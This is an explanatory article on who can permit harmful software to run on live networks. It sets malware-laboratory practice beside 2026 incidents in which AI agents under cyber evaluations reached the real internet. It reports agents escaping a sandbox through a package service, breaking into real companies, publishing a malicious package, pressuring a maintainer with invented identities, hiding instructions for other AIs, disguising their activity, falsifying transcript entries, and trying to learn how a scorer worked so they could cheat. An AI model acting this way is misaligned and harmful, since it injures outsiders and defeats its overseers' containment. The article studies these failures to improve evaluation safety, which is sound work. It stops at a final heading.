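# Permission to run potentially harmful autonomous software on live networks, from malware laboratories to AI agent evaluations

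## What running harmful software on a live network means, and who can permit it

Security researchers study malicious software partly by running it, and for some questions they run it on machines connected to the internet. AI companies and government institutes now do something similar when they give an AI model a command line and a hacking task, often with its usual safeguards turned off, to see how far it gets. In both cases, a program that may do damage runs on a live network, one that carries the traffic of people who have not agreed to take part in the test. The public internet is the main example.

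Malware researchers have run harmful software on live networks since at least the mid-2000s, and they have developed practices, tools and some legal protection for doing so. AI evaluators started later. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each reported that agents under test had reached real systems belonging to outsiders. Who gave permission for such a test, and who could have, is now a practical question. Answering it requires some knowledge of what these programs are and why people connect them to the internet.

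### Malware, botnets and the need for a connection

*Malware*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, defines malware as software or firmware meant to carry out unauthorised processes that harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. This includes viruses, worms, spyware and ransomware. The kind that matters most here turns a device into a bot. *BotScan* (Alam, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses "bot" to mean a device that malware has infected and made part of a botnet, a group of such devices under common control. New bots report to a command-and-control server, or command server, which orders them to send spam or flood a website with traffic, for example.

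Researchers learn a good deal from reading a bot's code, but much of what the bot does is not in it. The text of the spam and the list of targets arrive later, from the command server. *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (2026) points out that much of the malware that infects routers, cameras and similar devices stays idle until the first order comes, so a sample that cannot reach its server never shows its malicious behaviour. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes the resulting dilemma, drawing on six years of running a malware "farm", a set of deliberately infected machines behind a controlled gateway. If analysts let a sample run freely, it may send spam, join attacks and commit advertising fraud, but if they cut it off completely, it will almost surely not work as its makers intended.

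Using a simulated internet helps avoid the risks of a live network, but small flaws in the simulation can spoil the experiment. When Kreibich and colleagues pointed spam bots of the Waledac family at a dummy mail server, the bots stopped working because the dummy did not return the greeting that Google's real mail server sends. The WannaCry worm of 2017 began by looking up a nonsense web address that nobody had registered, and went on to infect other machines only if the lookup failed. ADMIN Magazine explains that WannaCry shut itself down in a laboratory whose simulated internet answered every request, because the lookup succeeded. An analyst who saw only that run would not have seen the worm spread.

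So a useful result often requires some contact with the real internet, though the contact can be limited and brief. Alam and colleagues activated 1,842 recent samples, let the malware run for three hours and recorded the traffic to learn what a bot first sends to its command server. They then sent copies of those messages to chosen ranges of internet addresses and found 896 live servers, 112 of them missing from three widely used threat-intelligence feeds. A quarter of the samples gave inconclusive results because they did not start or could not reach or handle their servers. *An Orchestrated Sandbox for Side-Channel Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems Malware* (2025) describes another current system, which gives a sample full internet access at first, records what comes back, and replays the recording offline in later runs.

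### AI agents and the tests that evaluators run on them

An AI agent, roughly as *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) defines it, is a language model connected to tools, memory and a place to execute commands, so that it can pursue a task over many steps. With a command line, an agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again without a person approving each step. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what harm a model could do. The evaluator may be the model's developer, a contractor or a government institute.

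Tests of hacking ability usually take one of two forms. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent has to find a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The flag is the same every time someone solves the challenge, according to the UK government's institute for testing AI models (AISI, 2024), so answers are easy to mark. A cyber range is a larger test in which the agent attacks a controlled network that simulates real systems, much as an intruder would attack a company.

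Every such test has a scope, meaning the systems the agent is authorised to access and the actions it is authorised to take. Siddik advises evaluators to state the scope in advance, list every tool, password and route out of the test environment, and try those routes before the run. It is easy to leave part of the scope unstated. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) admits that the institute had not told its agents not to trick people, because it had not been clear with earlier models that this instruction was needed.

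Researchers have different reasons for connecting bots and agents to the internet. A bot may do nothing without its server, so there may be nothing to measure unless it is connected. An agent in a cyber range already has its target and can start work without the internet. AISI gave its agents open access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker can do. It switched off the developers' misuse filters for much the same reason, to measure the most a model could achieve. These are respectable reasons, but they concern how realistic the measurement is rather than whether anything can be measured.

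### Four different things called permission

A laboratory that says it has permission for a live run may mean any of four things, and they come from different people.

| Permission | Who gives it | What it covers | Whom it cannot bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of the target's owner | The person or organisation that owns the system under attack | The systems and actions within the agreed scope | The owner of any other system, even one that the test reaches through the target |
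| Protection from prosecution or suit | Legislatures, through exceptions in statutes; prosecutors or possible claimants, through promises | Conduct that meets the stated conditions | Other countries' courts; where the protection is a promise, anyone who did not make it |
| Tolerance by the networks that carry the traffic | Internet providers, hosting companies and online platforms | Use of their own equipment and services, on their terms | Other networks along the route, and the people who receive the traffic |
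| Recognition of the laboratory as competent | Accrediting bodies, ethics boards, or companies that supply restricted models | The laboratory's methods, staff or plans | Everyone outside the arrangement |

The owner's consent is simplest when the evaluator owns the target. When an agent breaks into a machine in AISI's own cyber range, it attacks a machine that AISI set up for that purpose. Consent is harder to establish when the owner is a criminal. In *Conducting Cybersecurity Research Legally and Ethically*, a survey of US law from about 2008, Burstein imagines a researcher who discovers that a botnet's command server has a flaw and could be knocked offline. Sending code to do that could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, even though the server is used for crime. Burstein sees a better argument where the researcher's own infected machine sends a crafted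 message over the channel that the botnet's operator set up, since the operator has "arguably consented" to messages from bots, but such consent is a weak basis for a project.

The US Wiretap Act forbids intercepting the contents of electronic communications in real time, but its "provider exception" lets a network operator's employees intercept what they need to protect the operator's rights and property. University researchers who study attacks on their campus network can work within that exception if the people who run the network cooperate. The exception covers only interception, so it does not protect a researcher whose malware leaves the campus and infects a hospital. Burstein thinks a criminal conviction for such a leak is unlikely, because the hacking statute requires intent to cause damage, but a civil suit for negligence remains conceivable.

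Networks seldom put their tolerance of a laboratory in writing. Mostly they do not cut it off, and that can change without notice. In June 2009 a widely used blocklist of suspected spam sources listed the machines of Kreibich and colleagues. This surprised them, because the only outside contact they had allowed was a single test email to a Gmail server. The bots had identified themselves with a recognisable string of letters, and Google detected it and passed the senders' addresses to blocklist providers. The team stopped allowing even test emails. Platforms do put what they tolerate in writing, in their terms of service. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, confirmed to AISI that some of what AISI's agents did there in July 2026 broke those terms.

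Recognition is the easiest of the four to mistake for a general licence. AISI can switch off developers' filters because the developers treat it as a trusted testing partner. That trust gave the institute a more dangerous program to test, but no rights over anyone else's computer. The same limit applies to formal accreditation, in which an outside body certifies a laboratory against a published standard, and to approval by a research ethics board. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a guide to research ethics in computing funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, warns that a board may waive the need for consent without reducing the legal risk, if a statute requires consent. It also doubts that boards have enough technical expertise to recognise which projects carry more than minimal risk.

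Malware research, then, appears to rest on several of these permissions rather than a single licence. Burstein found few outright bans in US law, but it was hard to work out which of the many statutes and doctrines on privacy, computer abuse, injury and contract applied to a given project. The federal statutes on the privacy of communications had no exception for research, although the one on health records did. *The Menlo Report* offers principles but doesn't recommend a particular way to enforce them. Neither work describes an authority that licenses people to run live malware, but Burstein covers only the United States, and another country may issue such a licence.

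Permission comes from several sources, so a laboratory can have some of the permissions it needs without noticing that others are missing. In July 2026, AISI owned its target and had the developers' trust, but its agents still broke a platform's rules.

### The people who agreed to nothing

Suppose a laboratory owns the target, a statute protects the laboratory, its internet provider knows about the testing and does not object, and an accrediting body has inspected the premises. If the program under test then sends something to a stranger's computer, it does so without the stranger's consent. None of the four permissions supplies that consent, because nobody who granted them could give it on the stranger's behalf.

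Research ethics has two partial answers, consent by proxy and waiver of consent. *The Menlo Report* accepts that a network's owner may sometimes agree on behalf of its customers when asking each of them is impracticable. This suits a study of traffic on one provider's network, but it suits a bot or an agent with open internet access much less well, since nobody can say beforehand whose customers it will reach. Ethics boards can also waive consent altogether. The report gives the example of a botnet, where it is impossible to ask the owners of hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers. But impracticability is only one of the conditions for a waiver under the US rules. The research must also involve no more than minimal risk to its subjects, which is hard to promise for software whose purpose is to break into computers.

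The other answer compares the added risk with the risks people already run. Live malware might accidentally infect outside machines, even behind several layers of protection, and *The Menlo Report* asks boards to weigh that possibility against the risks users face every day, including infection, and against the value of the research. This comparison is reasonable for one more copy of a worm that is already widespread online. It works badly for the most serious episode in AISI's tests, in which an agent created false identities to pressure a particular volunteer into accepting malicious code, because most people don't ordinarily face that online.

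A laboratory also cannot protect strangers just by letting out only the traffic that looks harmless. In 2008 Kreibich and colleagues ran bots from the Storm botnet that relayed messages for other machines. They let the control traffic out and diverted everything else to a dummy server. In June the dummy server received unexpected connection attempts. Someone further up the botnet was using the relays to log in to websites and plant malicious code in their pages. Articles at the time often said that these relay bots did nothing malicious themselves, and a team that believed this could have let the attacks through.

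People who have run such systems disagree about how much this should worry a laboratory. The builders of Botlab, a platform for studying spam botnets, concluded that even a "benign" message to a botnet could cause other bots to send harmful traffic, and they stopped analysing new samples. Kreibich and colleagues, who recount this, are more optimistic. They argue that tight enough containment, meaning technical limits on what the program can reach, can guarantee that outsiders come to no harm even if the experiment fails. This guarantee holds only if the program cannot break out of its virtual machine and analysts can tell its control traffic from its attacks. If either condition fails, outsiders have no protection, whatever permissions the laboratory holds.

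## What happened when AI agents under test reached the internet in 2026

In most of the incidents that AI companies and evaluators reported in 2026, the agent already had a working internet connection, so it did not need to break out. Either the evaluator had granted the connection or nobody had noticed it was there.

Sorting the cases by how the agent got online shows what the evaluator got wrong, though not how badly the agent behaved. In cases of *permitted access misused*, the evaluator deliberately turned on internet access and the agent used it outside the scope of the test. In cases of *mistaken access*, the evaluator thought the test was offline when it was not. In an *escape*, the containment worked until the agent broke through it.

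| Case | Who ran the test | Was internet access intended? | Safeguards switched off | What the agents did to outsiders | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, four incidents, the earliest in January | Anthropic, in the environment of a contractor, Irregular | No: mistaken access | Misuse filters and monitoring | Broke into real organisations' systems; published a malicious software package | Stolen credentials and user data, deleted records; the package ran on 15 outside systems |
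| Google's Gemini, May | Irregular | No: mistaken access | Unclear | Entered three companies' systems | Reportedly no loss of information |
| An OpenAI model in Irregular's environment | Irregular | No: mistaken access | Some safeguards reduced | Broke into a website and used credentials for it | None beyond the site's own data |
| A Meta model in Irregular's environment | Irregular | No: mistaken access | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
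| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, July | AISI | Yes: permitted access misused | Developers' misuse filters | 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project | None |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | No: escape | Misuse filters and other safeguards of the public products | Broke into Hugging Face and an application on the cloud platform Modal | Stolen credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories |
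| OpenAI's models and RubyGems, May | OpenAI | No: escape, according to a press report | Unclear | Interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software | Unclear |
| An OpenAI research model, September | OpenAI | Apparently not | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Mistaken access in one contractor's environment

Irregular is a security company that tests AI models for developers, usually before release, in simulated attack scenarios that it builds. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs a model reached the internet from Irregular's environment and broke into a real organisation's systems. The prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation with no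 internet access, and neither company knew this was wrong. The models ran without the usual misuse filters and monitoring, but they kept their safety training.

Four of the six runs affected the same real company. The scenario's fictional company shared its name with a real website, and when the model Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real site. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic adds in a later, longer assessment that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them.

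In the fifth run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account and treated a phone number as necessary to get one, so it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found a free email provider. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, previously unknown to the model, that scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

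In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets and compromised one company's application. Late in the run, it identified the machine it had entered as unrelated to the exercise and stopped. Anthropic at first found this somewhat reassuring, since the newest of the three models had behaved best. But when its researchers restarted the run from earlier points, the model kept attacking in most of the repeats, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

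In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its July search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. In that incident, from January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. A much wider search, over roughly 481 million transcripts, found no further cases of similar or greater severity. The July figure of about one run in 23,500 leaves out the fourth incident. It also doesn't show how often a connected agent attacks outsiders, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did.

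Other developers' models also reached real systems in this way. OpenAI (2026) described a model whose instructions also said that it was offline. It exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Google's case became public in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. The fictional company in this test also shared its name with a real one. Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says that it reportedly retrieved no information. Sabin also names Meta among the affected developers but does not say what its model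 did.

Irregular and Anthropic give somewhat different accounts. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and treats the later disclosures as the same underlying problem, while Anthropic counted three different fictional scenarios in its first three incidents alone. The two companies also disagree about the instructions. Anthropic says none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. Irregular says that in the scenario with the unlucky company name, the model received the internal addresses where it should find the target. Both accounts could be true, since telling an agent where the target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere.

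There was also confusion about the internet connection. Irregular calls the access unintentional, but it also argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. A source told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own expectations of how the tests would run. It seems nobody had a complete and correct description of them. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Such rare incidents are easy to miss because the logs are full of intended attacks.

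### Permitted access misused at the UK institute

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. To compare two cyber ranges, the institute ran seven models through them in 122 runs. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The Mythos 5 rate is far higher than Anthropic or Irregular reported, although the denominators differ and AISI's agents had an open connection and a hard task from the start.

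In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project with the help of invented supporters. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files directly to real people to persuade them or their AI coding assistants to run its code. It hid instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and follow them.

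Some activity spread from one run to another. An agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions. It reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, and it made a server carrying attack code reachable from the internet. The server set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside machine contacted the server.

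AISI found no harm to anyone. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being alert, so the absence of harm is weak evidence that the set-up was safe.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI measures hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must retrieve a flag by exploiting a specified software weakness. The agents in the July tests were supposed to work alone and offline, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they used this service as a message board, then exploited flaws in it to reach the public internet. An unreleased research model was responsible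 for most of the activity, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Neither model had the misuse filters, system prompts or automatic review of OpenAI's public products.

The best outside account of the agents' conduct comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, working with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They divided up the work and assigned one another tasks, though not always smoothly. To get results that would help the group, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success. Redwood Research's web version of the report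 (2026) adds that once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in.

According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 production workers in Hugging Face's dataset service, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. One agent had earlier taken control of part of a Modal customer's application, which gave it a base for later attacks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the only customer assets the agents accessed on its systems were solutions to hacking challenges, stored in five datasets. The agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

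Agents had started trying to get online two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and it tried to reach the internet through the package service. By 26 May other agents had succeeded. The research model behind the July attack had trained during this period. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems and test limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and training then reinforced this behaviour. The model may already have been inclined to look for a way out when the July test began.

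METR's investigation was limited in time and scope. The team spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and excluded the May events and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's text, and METR acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale. The main findings are probably still sound because they rest on tens of thousands of messages, but the counts are estimates.

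OpenAI had at least two other cases in 2026. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The model could have been given access by mistake or could have escaped.

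### Why the agents acted as they did

Anthropic's first explanation was that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. A good deal of evidence supported this. The prompts had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models repeatedly wrote the same thing in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing a malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that someone had staged the environment, because it did not recognise the certificates that secured its connections and the systems' clocks showed 2026.

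Anthropic no longer fully accepts this explanation, and thinks it relied too heavily on what the models *said* they believed. Its researchers took the transcript of the PyPI attack, edited the evidence to make the environment look more real, and let Mythos 5 continue the run. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw single pieces of output without the run's history were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic calls the pattern biased reasoning, combined with recklessness in pursuit of the task.

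AISI's researchers reached a similar view of their own case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They started from a summary of the run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, and added facts indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue the task, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached the internet. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered after about four added facts that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts.

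Six of the seven models in that comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked directly, they answered that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons more often than the others. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant might keep the same file.

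These experiments took place in simulations, so a model that wrote "this is simulated" was right, and Anthropic is cautious about applying its results to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues left the newer GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. The models also differed. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and assumed it was in scope because the company had the right name and was reachable. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often.

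The agents' beliefs about simulation explain very little of the Hugging Face attack. In its reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. Redwood Research's version of the METR report concludes that agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway because it would help the other agents on the board.

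METR found that the models went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Early reports, such as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, had followed OpenAI in saying that they went for the test's answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the models had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they wrongly thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

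Hard or broken tasks come up in nearly every case. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR thinks many of them were unintentionally impossible. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the scope. Two of Anthropic's incidents began when the model could not reach its simulated target. Anthropic later built a hacking exercise with no solution inside its scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, some of AISI's agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

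Unstated limits made this worse. OpenAI points out that AISI's prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but did not explain what agents could do on the open internet. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet in its own cases. Järviniemi and colleagues have some evidence for this. With the 16 facts about the maintainer alone, which showed who would get hurt, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25, which is still too many if the instruction is the only protection.

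The missing safeguards also mattered. Anthropic's tests suggest that the misuse filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. Axios reports a smaller case at Xbow, a company whose agents probe clients' systems with permission. Xbow forgot to switch on its guardrails in a laboratory test, and its agent broke into a system and used stolen credentials to explore further. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI, by contrast, had turned their filters off deliberately.

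### What each kind of failure means for permission

When an evaluator deliberately grants internet access, someone else can review that decision. AISI allowed its agents to go online but did not decide in enough detail what they could do there, and a reviewer could have asked about this. Such a decision also goes out of date. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time and no longer is. By 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had tightened its controls and could resume most of its evaluations.

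Mistaken access is harder to deal with, because people do not ask permission for something they do not know they are doing. The models in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases were told in their instructions that they were offline, and the companies would presumably have told a regulator the same. A rule that applied only to live-internet tests would not have covered any of the cases from Irregular's environment, including those in which outsiders lost data. To cover them, the rule would have to include dangerous tests that are supposed to be offline and require evidence that they are. It would also have to specify whether the developer or the contractor supplies that evidence, since both had misunderstood the set-up.

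If an agent escapes during a test, the evaluator's truthful description of the test can become false partway through. The line between an escape and permitted access is also less clear than it seems. OpenAI had deliberately left a narrow path for software packages, and its agents forced their way through it. Anyone approving a test like that would have to consider what a program could do with each such path if it were better at hacking than expected. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That standard is hard to meet when the test is meant to find out how capable the model is.

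## Deciding whether a test needs the live internet

A test that doesn't use the internet requires far fewer permissions, because the program should then reach only people who have agreed to take part. The first decision is therefore how much of the internet the program must reach for the result to mean anything. There are five main options, and one test can combine several.

| Option | What the program can reach | What the test loses | What can still go wrong |
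|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | Only the machines in the test | Any behaviour that depends on a reply from outside | The isolation may be faulty without anyone noticing |
| Simulated internet | Stand-in servers that give plausible replies | Behaviour that depends on exactly the right reply; the program may also detect the simulation | The same |
| Recorded traffic | Replies captured during an earlier live run | Anything the program tries that is not in the recording | The same, and somebody has to do the live run first |
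| Short list of allowed destinations | A few real servers | Behaviour that involves any other server | Harm to the listed servers, or to others through them |
| Open access | The whole internet | Least of the five | Harm to anyone the program can reach |

A test can be unrealistic even with internet access. For *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (2012), Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues ran 10,670 malware samples with a filtered internet connection, and only 39.7% produced any network traffic. Some of the active samples contacted servers that security organisations had already taken over, which happened in 15% of runs of Sality, a common malware family. Waledac bots that shared an internet address with other machines mostly sent spam, while those with their own public address relayed traffic for the botnet, so a laboratory that used only one of these connection types would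 have missed part of Waledac's behaviour.

A short list of permitted connections can prevent a laboratory from studying the software it set out to test. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013), the companion volume to *The Menlo Report*, reports that the Botlab team limited its bots to a few known command servers and, as a result, had to stop analysing the Storm botnet. Storm's servers were disguised and did not use fixed ports, the numbered channels by which a firewall can tell connections apart.

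Recorded network responses may be enough to test a malware sample, because it makes roughly the same requests each time. They are less suitable for an AI agent, whose requests vary and will soon include a page that nobody recorded. However, much of what an agent legitimately needs, such as software packages and manuals, is public and can be copied into the test environment beforehand, whereas a laboratory cannot copy commands that a malware operator has not yet sent.

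### What malware researchers chose

Rossow and colleagues also surveyed 36 papers, published between 2006 and 2011, whose results depended on running malware. About two fifths of the papers came from leading security conferences. They assessed whether each paper used correct data, described its methods openly, and ran realistic and safe experiments. The criteria for realism included using current malware, testing on real networks and allowing the malware internet access. The only safety criterion was that researchers deploy containment and describe it. At a minimum, the containment had to divert spam and infection attempts and suppress floods of traffic meant to knock a site offline.

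Three quarters of the surveyed papers allowed internet access. By the survey's count, containment was relevant to 28 papers, but only 21% of those used it. Another 71% gave too little information to tell, and two papers stated that they had deliberately used no containment. At the leading conferences, the share using containment was only slightly higher, at 27%. Only one paper met every applicable criterion among the ten that the survey rated most important, and 58% of the papers missed three or more.

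The 71% figure reflects only what the researchers reported in their papers and related technical reports. The reviewers did not contact them, so some of those teams may have had excellent containment and not described it for lack of space. But a journal referee or an ethics board reading the same papers could not have told a careful team from a careless one. The survey is also old, and practice may have improved since.

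The survey treats containment as mandatory and internet access as recommended, and it recommends access only while "deferring legal and ethical considerations for a moment". Most of the papers allowed internet access but did not make clear whether the software was contained.

### Judging each connection separately

A laboratory does not have to make one decision for the whole test. Alwabel, Shi and colleagues, in *Safe and Automated Live Malware Experimentation on Public Testbeds* (2014), propose deciding connection by connection, in four steps:

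1. Block the connection and see whether the malware needs it.
2. If it does, send the connection to a stand-in server that gives generic replies.
3. If that is not enough, analyse the malware's code to work out which reply it expects, and build a stand-in that gives it.
4. If that fails as well, let the connection out and watch it, ready to cut it off.

For the first step, the laboratory measures the number and variety of the sample's system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system). If the sample does less when its connection is blocked than when it gets a reply, or stops altogether, it needs the connection. The fourth step is for cases such as a sample that waits for a decryption key only its controller has.

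Alwabel and colleagues tried the early steps on 600 samples, running each for 20 minutes in isolation and then with generic replies. Of these, 390 (65%) tried to reach another machine. The rest did not, although some might have done so in a longer run. Most of the web requests whose purpose the team could identify were attempts to contact a command server or download a program. The team took this to suggest that malware communicates in a limited number of ways and that stand-ins could cover many of them. The team had not yet built the firewall that the full scheme needs, so the later steps were still a plan.

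No traffic is free of risk in this scheme. A single request for a web page is harmless, but thousands of machines making the same request at once can overwhelm a site. The laboratory therefore has to monitor how its traffic affects the receiving end and tighten the rules when it sees signs of scanning, flooding or spam. Alwabel and colleagues also argue that refusing to offer live runs creates its own risk, because novices without access to a safe shared facility may run malware carelessly elsewhere.

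Part of their reasoning does not carry over to AI agents. They concede that an exploit for a previously unknown flaw could get past their checks, but they think this very unlikely, citing a count of only 18 such exploits discovered between 2008 and 2011. An evaluator cannot assume such exploits will be rare when the agent being tested may invent new ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found and used a previously unknown flaw to get online.

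The test for need carries over better to AI agent evaluations. An evaluator can run the same exercise with and without internet access and compare the scores. If they match, the connection adds risk without adding information. AISI's July tests compared two cyber ranges, but the agents had internet access in both, so the comparison could not show how access affected the scores.

### How ethics review weighs harm to outsiders

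It may be wrong to allow a live connection even when a test clearly needs one. US research rules protect "human subjects", meaning living people whom a researcher collects data about by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. A stranger whose computer catches an escaped worm may not fit this definition. *The Menlo Report* therefore asks researchers and ethics boards to consider whether the work could harm anyone, including people who do not count as subjects. It applies four principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing no harm and achieving the best balance of benefit over harm), justice, and respect for law and the public interest.

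Under beneficence, a board weighs the risk to individuals against the benefit to society, not counting the researcher's own benefit. The researcher has to identify the risks rather than rely on the board to find them, and explain how to manage them. Bailey and colleagues also ask the most important question for live tests, whether a simulated or isolated environment could give the same results, at least at first.

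*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), a study of the Storm botnet, had a good reason to use the live internet. It measured how often spam leads to a sale, which depends on how hundreds of millions of people respond to unwanted email, and no simulated internet contains those people. The computers that sent Storm's spam got their instructions through relay bots. The team ran eight of these relays on its own machines, behind a gateway that could block unexpected behaviour. As instructions passed through, the team changed the links in the spam to point to its own copies of the spammers' websites.

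The relays handled instructions for about 469 million emails in March and April 2008. One campaign sent nearly 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy and led to 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million emails. When someone tried to buy, the copied site returned an error page without asking for a name or card number. A trial that sent a million emails to volunteers would most likely have recorded no attempted purchases, and the volunteers would have known they were in a trial. The other two campaigns tried to trick people into installing Storm. The team substituted a harmless program that reported back once and stopped, and it ran 541 times.

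Kanich and colleagues defend the study by arguing that it strictly reduced harm. The same people would have received the same spam without it, because the computers sending it switched to other relays whenever one of the team's failed. The team's relays did not send spam themselves or break into any computers. People who clicked on an altered link reached a harmless site instead of malware or a criminal's order form. They had not consented, and the team deceived them, but it is hard to name anyone the study left worse off.

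Bailey and colleagues also recount a case to which this defence does not apply. In March 2009 a BBC technology programme bought the use of a botnet, sent spam to its own email accounts and flooded a website whose owner had agreed to it. The owners of the hijacked computers had not agreed, and their machines sent traffic that they would not otherwise have sent, though they might have sent similar traffic for someone else.

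A live AI evaluation is closer to the BBC's case than to the Storm study because the evaluator creates the risk. During AISI's tests, an agent pressured a maintainer, which would not have happened without the tests. The evaluator therefore has to argue that the benefit to society outweighs the risk. It can make that argument, but the strength of the argument depends on how much the live connection adds.

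### The case that attackers use the internet

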